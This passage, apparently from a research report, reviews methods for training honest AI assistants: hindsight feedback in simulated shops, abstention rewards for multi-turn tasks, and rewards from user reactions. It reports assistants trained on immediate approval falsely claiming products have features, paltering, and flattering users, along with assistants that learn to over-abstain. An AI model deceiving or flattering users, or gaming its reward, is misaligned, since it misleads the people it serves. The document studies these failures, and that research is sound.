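The simulated shopper chose between the stores under three conditions that differed in what it knew. With immediate feedback, it had seen only the conversations. With partial hindsight, it also learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it had full information, including about the products it had not bought. The shopper judged a finished conversation in every condition, so the reward covered the same number of turns and only the shopper's knowledge of the result changed.

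### Foresight and hindsight value

A shopper who rates the assistant before the television arrives has to predict whether it will be suitable. Liang and colleagues call this predicted utility the foresight value. In slightly simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[\,U(s,z)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ stands for the facts about the products, $z$ for the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ for the utility of what the shopper then buys. The average is taken over the shopper's own beliefs $b$ about the facts. Those beliefs depend on $z$, which depends on what the assistant wrote, so the assistant can raise its score by making the shopper more optimistic.

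The hindsight value takes the facts from somewhere else:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[\,U(s,z)\,\big]$$

$P_W$ is a world model, which simulates what happens after the conversation. The shopper's state of mind still matters because it determines what the shopper buys, but it no longer affects whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that no television in the shop has 8K but the assistant claims that one does. The shopper is now 95 percent sure that it has 8K and buys it. The foresight value of the false claim is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while an honest reply leads to no purchase and has a value of 0. A rater who has to predict the result will prefer the false claim. Once the rater learns that the television is only 4K, the value of the false claim drops to −1 and the rater prefers the honest reply.

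### How accurate does the simulation have to be?

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an imperfect world model, because the model's errors don't depend on the reply, so the assistant has no incentive to manipulate them. That seems right about manipulation, but an assistant can also benefit from an error it didn't cause.

Let $p$ be the probability that the world model wrongly simulates the 4K television as suitable. The false claim is then worth

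$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

and the honest reply is still worth 0. With $p = 0.3$, the false claim scores −0.4 and honesty wins. With $p = 0.6$, it scores 0.2, so training favours the false claim even though nothing the assistant wrote had any effect on $p$. Independence stops the assistant from talking its way to a better simulated outcome, but the simulation must still be accurate enough to rank the replies correctly.

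*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. It defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second does better in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, though it derives a "safe horizon" within which a developer can avoid a relaxed form of it. A chat assistant can behave in a very large number of ways, so the result probably applies. For example, a shopping assistant might learn to recommend televisions with no listed resolution if the world model tends to overrate them.

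It can be hard to keep the simulated outcome independent of the assistant's claims. A language model that reads the conversation before simulating the outcome might accept the assistant's claim about 8K as fact. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, which is easy in the shopping example because the television's resolution doesn't depend on the chat. In the log-file example, a simulator has to read the code in the reply to predict whether the script runs, and a confident explanation beside the code could mislead the simulator just as it misleads a human rater. Running the code would avoid this problem.

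The theory also assumes that a rater can judge results correctly once they have happened, as Liang and colleagues state in the first version of the paper. That assumption is safe for screen resolution but much less safe for career advice, since people rarely find out how a job they turned down would have gone.

The simulation has to run for long enough too. If it stops $N$ steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants can be wrong by at most

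$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, this limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. This difficulty does not arise in the shop because the result is known as soon as the shopper buys.

### Higher ratings, worse purchases

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

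| Feedback used in training | Rating, DPO | Utility, DPO | Rating, PPO | Utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Ratings climbed during training with immediate feedback, but utility fell sharply. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated shoppers bought something without the feature they needed and would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, ratings and utility both rose.

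In one scenario, the shopper needed an 8K television, but the shop had only three 4K models, priced at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the two cheaper ones had 8K, and the shopper bought the cheapest. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that none of the three met the requirement, and the shopper bought nothing.

These experiments don't separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of knowing the facts. A rater with the product list could have caught the false claim before any purchase. None of Liang and colleagues' three conditions includes such a rater, so the delay itself may not have contributed to the improvement. But when nobody can look up the results of advice in advance, waiting may be the only way to get the facts.

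One experiment used a less accurate simulation, with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model as the world model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one. With PPO, utility dropped from 0.18 to 0.12, which is still far better than −0.71. This is encouraging, but the outcome was a yes-or-no fact about one product, so even a weak model had few ways to get it wrong. The paper's first version also describes the outcome shown to the rater as ground truth from the system. The main results are therefore better evidence for accurate hindsight than for imperfect hindsight.

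A fixed simulator can also become less reliable during training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model learned to propose changes to other language models while a world model predicted how well each change would work. The researchers carried out some of the proposals to check the predictions. Early on, feedback from a fixed world model was about as good as feedback from one they kept updating, but it became less reliable as the proposing model changed. Iterative Policy Optimization needs fresh value estimates after each release for much the same reason.

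Partial hindsight has another gap, because the shopper learns nothing about the products they didn't buy. In a published failure case, the shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the shopper bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the purchase would have looked like a success, although its utility was 770/950, or about 0.81.

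The same gap could reward an assistant for falsely saying that nothing in the shop is suitable, because the shopper leaves without finding out. A correct recommendation should still win a direct comparison, since the shopper ends up with the right product. But the false claim would beat a bad recommendation, so an assistant that isn't sure might learn to send people away. Oracle hindsight would expose the false claim, though it requires information that a real customer seldom has.

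### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. One version was trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) and the other with partial hindsight (RLHS). Ten people used each assistant in each of ten scenarios. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received replies the models had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and these choices gave the regret rate.

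| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Shoppers gave the two assistants practically identical immediate ratings, so they didn't show the preference for reassuring replies that the argument about apparent progress assumes. Their ratings still couldn't have corrected the problem, because the misleading assistant scored as well as the honest one. With the RLHS assistant, a shopper's first rating correlated significantly with how well the purchase turned out, but with the RLHF assistant it didn't.

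The differences in the other three rows are large. The difference in utility is very unlikely to be due to chance if each participant counts as an independent test, but that assumption somewhat overstates the precision because the replies came from only ten scenarios. The RLHF assistant gave false information in 80 percent of those scenarios and the RLHS assistant in none. Participants had no money at stake and typically finished in about five minutes, so their regret was milder than that of someone who has paid for the wrong television.

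All the training feedback came from a simulated shopper, so it matters how closely that shopper resembles people. In a separate check, 30 people compared the two stores in each of ten training scenarios. The majority chose the same store as the simulated shopper every time, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. But majority votes hide disagreement, and the simulated users in PRISM-X got the average ranking right while predicting individual preferences badly.

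### What happened to "not specified"

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, measured something close to abstention. It reused the shop and the assistants trained on immediate feedback, but varied the cheapest product's entry in the product list, where the required feature could be present, absent or not specified. Another model then classified what the assistant told the shopper. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B made each kind of claim before and after RLHF.

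| Product list | "It has the feature" | "Uncertain" | "It lacks the feature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, the assistant usually admitted when information was missing. Afterwards, it did so less than one time in ten. It also became much less likely to tell shoppers that the cheapest product lacked what they needed. This is the closest any experiment so far has come to directly counting the admissions an assistant stops making when it is trained on immediate approval.

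The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the features and used its answer probabilities to measure its beliefs. After RLHF, its claims to shoppers matched those beliefs much less closely. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. If they are right, better product data would have helped little.

Some of the misleading replies paltered, meaning they used only true statements to create a false impression, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and its estimated effect on utility went from −0.49 to −0.89. A fact-checker that checks each sentence separately could miss it entirely. A reward based on the purchase could still penalise it, because the shopper ends up with the wrong product whether or not the reply contained a false statement.

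These counts compare the assistant before and after training on immediate feedback, so they measure the harm but not whether hindsight repairs it. One example from *RLHS* suggests that hindsight can. A shopper wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films, and the product list had no information on 3D for the cheapest of the three, at $953. The RLHF assistant claimed that all three could play them. The RLHS assistant said that the list didn't specify whether the $953 model had 3D and recommended one for $1,475 that definitely did. As in reply B of the log-file example, the assistant admitted a problem and offered a way forward.

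### Does the honesty carry over?

Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistants on other tasks without further training. On TruthfulQA, where models choose between a true answer and a tempting false one, RLHS training raised the starting model's score and RLHF training lowered it. In HaluEval, models judge whether a text contains made-up information, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the three parts of HaluEval.

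| | Starting model | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

RLHF worsened results by more than RLHS improved them on two of the three benchmarks. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up information in a text, and a model that can do this may still make things up when it talks to a customer.

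The researchers also used TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests that includes a sycophancy test, which measures how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. Liang and colleagues report that RLHS consistently beat the baselines on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TrustLLM. This is still weak evidence about the log-file example, because an assistant gets little practice at disagreeing with people in the shop, where the shoppers lack information. The user with the log file has a plan that can't work and wants to keep it.

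In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training also beat RLHF at recommending restaurants and online courses. Both settings are structured much like the shop, with a price and eight attributes (each present, absent or unspecified) for every restaurant or course. These additional results make the finding more dependable for advice about a list of options with known features. It remains untested for debugging, where the assistant itself writes the code that fails.

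### Hindsight without a simulator

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied hindsight after real events. They built BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation and then rate it again after a related email arrives. In a two-week trial, eight people produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

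This fits the drop in ratings that human shoppers gave the RLHF assistant, but the evidence is weak. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, and its p-value of 0.045 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The email was also only a proxy, since it could arrive even if the person hadn't acted on the advice, and 69 percent of the captured conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so their trial doesn't show whether delayed ratings would produce a better assistant.

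A quicker source of hindsight is the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares how likely the model finds each token of its earlier reply with and without that message:

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is a token of the reply, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it, $x$ is the conversation up to that point and $o$ is the user's follow-up. If the user asked for a yes or no and complains about getting something else, the tokens that broke the instruction become less likely given the complaint, and training discourages them. An error message pasted in after a failed patch could work the same way. But the method can't help when the user hasn't noticed the problem. A shopper who believes the claim about 8K, for example, will probably thank the assistant rather than complain.

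*Future-as-Label* (2026) instead trains models to predict real events and rewards them according to what later happened. The training questions are about past events, but the researchers remove any information from after the prediction date. A language model may help decide how an event turned out, but it uses evidence that was unavailable to the predictor. This avoids relying on a simulated outcome or the rater's foresight.

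The approach would be harder to extend to advice, because an assistant's reply affects what the user does next. When a shopper buys the 4K television after a false recommendation, the record includes the result of that recommendation but not what the shopper would have done after an honest reply. A developer would need results from many similar conversations in which the assistant replied differently, or a simulation to fill in the missing results.

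## Rewarding an assistant for holding back an answer

In the simulated shop, the assistant scored higher by being honest because a false recommendation scored worse than none. Rewards based on checking answers usually don't penalize wrong answers this way, but a developer can instead reward the assistant for abstaining when it doesn't have enough information. Researchers have tried this on tasks in which the user explains what they want a little at a time.

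### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do on such tasks. They took instructions from standard tests and split each into "shards", short messages that together contain the same information. In one mathematics problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 percent. In the split version, the user first asks only how much profit a friend made on his home. The price, the repairs and the rise in value come in later turns. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and chooses the shard that best fits the conversation so far.

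Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. On average, the models scored 39 percent lower when they received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it whole. Listing all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5 percent, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models could also make an attempt at every turn and got credit for the best one, which should have made the split version easier.

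Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score fell by about 16 percent, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but their success varied much more from run to run.

Answering too early seems to be part of the reason. In programming and mathematics, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems that models answer early may be harder in other ways. But later attempts within a conversation also showed signs of leftover assumptions. By the end of a split conversation, attempts were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the same task given in one message.

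Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported losses for five models, from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These losses are in points and count only the final answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages.

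Warning a model that the user will probably leave things out doesn't help much. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o this warning in advance, its average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2.

### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

Suppose a conversation ends while a necessary fact is still missing, and the assistant has a 10 percent chance of guessing the answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing is worth 0.10 on average and abstaining is worth 0. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the guess is right, $a$ the reward for abstaining and $c$ the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing pays when

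$$p - c(1-p) > a, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

When $a$ and $c$ are both zero, any chance of being correct makes guessing worthwhile. A reward of 0.2 for abstaining ($a$) or a penalty of 0.25 for wrong answers ($c$), each on its own, makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 20 percent.

Suppose a GRPO group of four replies contains one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one abstention. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages the abstention exactly as much as each wrong guess.

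Rewarding the whole conversation partly addresses this problem, because the reward then counts the damage a bad guess can do to later answers when more information is coming. Suppose an assistant that waits succeeds 60 percent of the time. An early guess is right 10 percent of the time, and a wrong one lowers the chance of later success to 50 percent. Even if an early success counts in full, guessing is worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55, so waiting is better. If a wrong guess lowers the chance of later success only to 58 percent, guessing is worth about 0.62 and is better than waiting. At the last turn there are no later answers to spoil, so guessing is always better unless the assistant is rewarded for abstaining or penalized for errors.

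### Two rewards and a curriculum

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, added a reward for abstaining. Their method, RLAAR, uses split mathematics and programming problems, and the assistant writes all of its own replies during training. In most conversations the user eventually reveals everything. In about one in ten, the user stops with some pieces missing. Only the final reply earns a reward:

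$$r = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ if the answer is correct, otherwise } 0 & \text{(all pieces revealed)} \\ 1 \text{ if the assistant abstains, otherwise } 0 & \text{(pieces missing)} \end{cases}$$

Programs check both conditions. They compare mathematical answers with the known solution and run tests on code. The check for abstention only looks for the word "Abstain", so a reply that included the word and then guessed would still pass. But the developer knows when pieces are missing because the training procedure withheld them, so no rater has to decide whether the caution sounds reasonable.

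An untrained assistant seldom gets long conversations right, so it would seldom earn a reward if training started with them. RLAAR therefore starts with whole problems in one message and uses the average reward as a baseline. It then moves to problems split into two pieces, and adds another piece whenever the recent average reward reaches 80 percent of the baseline. If the baseline were 0.75, the assistant would have to average 0.60 before moving on. After the five-piece stage, the number of pieces varies at random.

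The pace made a large difference for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters). With the bar at 80 percent, the model reached the final stage in 90 steps. A bar of 60 percent took 40 steps but left the model worse at split tasks than before training. A bar of 100 percent took more than 1,000 steps and gave a worse result than 80 percent.

The table gives results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training. GPT-4o judged the abstentions and accepted any reply that indicated the question wasn't solvable yet.

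| Task | Correct, all pieces in one message | Correct, one piece per turn | Abstains when pieces are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.4% → 87.2% | 72.8% → 82.2% | 39.1% → 80.8% |
| Programming | 60.0% → 63.2% | 35.0% → 44.8% | 28.9% → 72.3% |
| Database queries | 76.0% → 77.6% | 46.1% → 63.2% | 31.1% → 69.7% |
| Function calls | 99.0% → 97.4% | 48.5% → 52.3% | 34.7% → 69.7% |

The habit of abstaining carried over to database and function-call problems, though the training data contained neither. Accuracy carried over well to database queries but barely to function calls. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro worked less well than the rewards. It raised Qwen3-8B's average abstention rate from 33.5 to 49.0 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for RLAAR, and did almost nothing to close the gap between split and whole tasks.

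### How much abstention to reward

The clearest evidence for the argument about guessing comes from an experiment on the smallest model, in which Li and colleagues varied the share of training conversations where the user withheld pieces of the task. In the table, "accuracy kept" is the model's accuracy on split tasks as a percentage of its accuracy when all the pieces come in one message.

| Conversations with pieces withheld | Accuracy kept | Abstains when pieces are missing |
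|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When only correct answers were rewarded, the model got better at tasks split across turns but abstained less often. It learned to guess when information was missing, even though its reward depended on the outcome of the whole conversation. Withholding pieces of the task in a tenth of the conversations reversed the drop in abstention. It also improved accuracy, which is consistent with the idea that premature answers harm later turns.

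The bottom half of the table shows the drawback of rewarding abstention. Abstaining is much easier to learn than solving the problem, and if it is rewarded often enough, the model stops trying to solve it. Let $m$ be the share of conversations with pieces withheld and $p$ the model's accuracy on the rest. A model that always answers earns an average reward of $(1-m)p$, and one that always abstains earns $m$. Before training, this model solved about 35 percent of split tasks. At that accuracy, always answering would earn about 0.32 at $m = 0.1$, and always abstaining would earn 0.10. At $m = 0.5$, always answering would earn about 0.18 and always abstaining 0.50. The two strategies earn the same reward when $m$ is about 0.26, which is roughly where accuracy starts to fall in the table. This estimate is rough because $p$ changes during training and the model can partly tell which conversations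 are incomplete. But it suggests that weaker models need a smaller share of conversations with pieces withheld, because they lose less reward by always abstaining.

Li and colleagues don't report separately how often the trained models abstained when they had all the information they needed. They can't have done so very often in the default set-up, since accuracy on split tasks rose. Users would still notice needless abstentions, because each one adds a turn to the conversation, but the reward doesn't depend on the number of turns.

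In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) ran into the same problem without using a reward for abstaining. They first trained models to imitate replies that put off answering. In later turns, these replies asked for a specific fact, and a judge checked that it was both missing and necessary. Such a question is more useful to a user than the bare word "Abstain", but after this stage the models put off answering too often.

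They corrected this by using the model as its own teacher. One copy sees all the pieces in a single message, while the other gets them over several turns. Training brings the second copy's word-by-word probabilities for the final answer closer to the first's. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message accuracy in mathematics. The models therefore needed a second kind of training to learn when to answer, in addition to the training that taught them to wait.

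### Repeating an earlier answer

Abstaining can prevent a bad early answer, but it doesn't help once the assistant has given one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* that the underlying problem is contextual inertia, a model's tendency to continue the reasoning in its own earlier replies even after the user has corrected it. On this account, an assistant may offer another patch after the first has failed because the first is still in the conversation it reads, whether or not it was ever rewarded for looking productive.

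To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o identify the cause of each failure in failed conversations about problems that the models could usually solve in one message. It traced roughly 70 to 90 percent of the errors to earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The final answer also resembled the previous reply about as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones, which suggests that the models reused their earlier work regardless of its quality.

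Their training method, RLSTA, uses the model's answers to complete, single-message problems as an "anchor". The researchers kept only conversations in which the model did worse than it would have with the same facts in one message. They then trained the last reply with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = R_v + \alpha R_s, \qquad R_s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{full}}, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/n}$$

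Here $R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second part, $R_s$, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would assign to the reply's $n$ tokens if it saw only $x_{\text{full}}$, the complete problem in one message. If the reply carries over a number from an outdated answer, the original model would assign that number a low probability, which lowers $R_s$. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of replies in the group. With eight replies, the anchor adds at most 0.125, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one.

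Training used only mathematics problems. The tests covered both problems given in pieces and "MT-Refine", in which the user first states the whole problem with some wrong values and then corrects them one at a time.

| Model and test | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics in pieces | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming in pieces | 31.2% | 33.6% | 35.0% |
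| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected mathematics | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics in pieces | 77.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming in pieces | 37.0% | 47.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected mathematics | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |

The anchor helped most when problems came in pieces, and some of the benefit carried over from mathematics to programming. It carried over less consistently to summarising long documents. Three of four models covered more of the important points after training, but Qwen2.5-7B did not improve.

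The results for corrected problems are more relevant to whether a model abandons earlier work. On these problems, an ordinary reward for the final answer produced almost all of the improvement. The anchor added one or two points for three of the four models tested and subtracted a little for the other. So a reward based on a real result can teach a model to drop an outdated answer, at least when the user points out exactly what has changed.

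Chen and colleagues also compared their method, RLSTA, with RLAAR, using Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over four tasks, RLSTA kept 74.4 percent of single-message accuracy and RLAAR kept 76.4 percent. RLSTA was better at mathematics and function calls, while RLAAR was better at databases and programming, where it had some relevant training data. Adding an instruction to abstain raised RLSTA to 77.3 percent, so the two approaches may work well together. CollabLLM, which is trained to ask clarifying questions, scored slightly below its starting model on the split problems in Chen and colleagues' tests.

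The anchor also worked almost as well without $R_v$, when no program checked the answers, which would be useful where no such check exists. But the method then assumes that the model would be right if it saw all the facts at once. In the log-file example, a single message containing the user's request for a patch might well produce the same doomed patch, and the anchor would reinforce it.

### Is the history really to blame?

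A more direct test is to change the conversation history. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* took finished conversations, replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final answer again. On tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9 percent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7 percent) into failures.

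Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score across all tasks by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the roughly 19 points the five models had lost on average from getting the task in pieces. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calls but fell by 13.3 on programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its own replies.

Part of the rescue rate may also be luck. In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers replaced one earlier reply at a time, then repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice each. Only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even though the settings were meant to minimise randomness.

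These results support a weaker version of contextual inertia than the 70 to 90 percent figure suggests. Earlier replies cause many failures, but they also contribute to many successes. A model that ignored its history would do little better than one that always followed it. A model needs to recognize which of its earlier replies are wrong, and it needs the same skill to know when admitting failure is justified.

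The problem also occurs outside artificially split tasks. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations between people and chatbots. In one, the user had code for one method of plotting data and asked to switch to another. The model carried over a distance setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code. When each old reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, a GPT-5 judge often rated the model's answers as good as or better than those based on the full history.

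### A better answer without an admission

RLAAR teaches an assistant to hold back an answer when the user hasn't supplied enough information. In the log-file example, the user has supplied enough, and the assistant has already failed once. RLAAR would class this as a solvable task, so changing course could earn reward if it led to working code, but admitting that the approach isn't working, without offering a better one, would earn 0. Another patch with a 10 percent chance of working would have a higher expected reward. To reward the admission, a developer would need training conversations in which the approach demonstrably can't succeed, similar to the impossible tasks that developers can give to agents.

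Like a clarifying question, "I can't answer yet" doesn't retract anything. Even the corrected problems in MT-Refine don't require a retraction, because the user gave the wrong values and the assistant's first answer may have been reasonable given those values.

Laban and colleagues tested a case in which the model really had failed. After a split conversation, a final message told the model that its earlier solutions were incorrect, listed all the pieces again and asked for another try. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when it received the original instruction in one message. Some of the rise must come from having one more attempt. The assistant in the log-file example gets less help than GPT-4o did, since the error message shows that one patch failed but not that every similar patch will.

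All of these tests score the answer, so a model can do well by switching to a better one without saying so. The anchor in RLSTA may even discourage the model from mentioning the switch. The original model calculates $R_s$ as if there had been no earlier attempt, which makes a sentence such as "my previous answer was wrong" very unlikely. Suppose a correct reply has 200 tokens with an average probability of 0.9, which gives $R_s = 0.9$. If 20 of those tokens are an admission with a probability of 0.1 each, $R_s$ drops to about 0.72. $\alpha$ makes this difference very small, but GRPO rescales the differences within each group, so when every reply in the group is correct, the anchor alone determines which ones training favours. The self-teaching in *Found in Conversation* could have a similar effect, because the copy of the model that acts as the teacher has no earlier attempt to acknowledge.

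Deleting the history has the same drawback, since an assistant that can't see its failed patch can't tell the user about it. A summary such as "The patch that deleted columns ran out of memory" avoids this because it records the failure in the conversation but leaves out the code that the model might copy.

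## Reactions of real users as the training signal

The person who needs an answer is often better placed to judge it than a paid annotator or a simulated user. A company that runs an assistant can record how its users react, such as by clicking thumbs-up or keeping code the assistant wrote, and train on those reactions. They are cheap to collect and come in enormous numbers. But someone who clicks straight after reading a reply hasn't seen what it leads to, so the click is still a single-turn reward.

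### Hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reactions from users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users can react to a reply with a heart emoji, called a "love" reaction. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to longer-term satisfaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta AI has enough users that this is sufficient.

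To test whether reactions were linked to longer-term satisfaction, they compared people's reactions on their first day with whether those people were still active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for other signs of interest, such as how many prompts people sent on the first day.

| First-day reaction, if its rate is 10 percentage points higher | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Love | +8% |
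| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so an 8 percent rise would take someone from a 50 percent chance of staying to about 52 percent. That is a small effect for a large change, since 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. It is also only a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer.

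The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. For each version, they compared the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried it, and the correlation was 0.95. The reward model can rank ordinary versions very well, but the correlation is weaker evidence about a version trained to raise the score, because that training also rewards replies that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

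Next, Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of three rewards. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on predicted hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
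| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Even if hearts caused people to stay, this increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 percent, based on the retention estimate.

The goodbyes come from people often giving a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the version that wasn't. Many of these questions were polite offers of further help, but the trend is the opposite of what CollabLLM's training encourages.

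Han and colleagues did not measure admissions of failure, but two of their findings are discouraging. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which suggests that they mainly measure warmth. An assistant would probably get more hearts for cheerfully offering another patch for the log file than for saying that the whole approach has failed.

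### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

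A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 0.3 higher than an agreeable reply, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeable reply 0.8 higher. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the correction's overall advantage is

$$(1-w)\times 0.3 - w \times 0.8 = 0.3 - 1.1w$$

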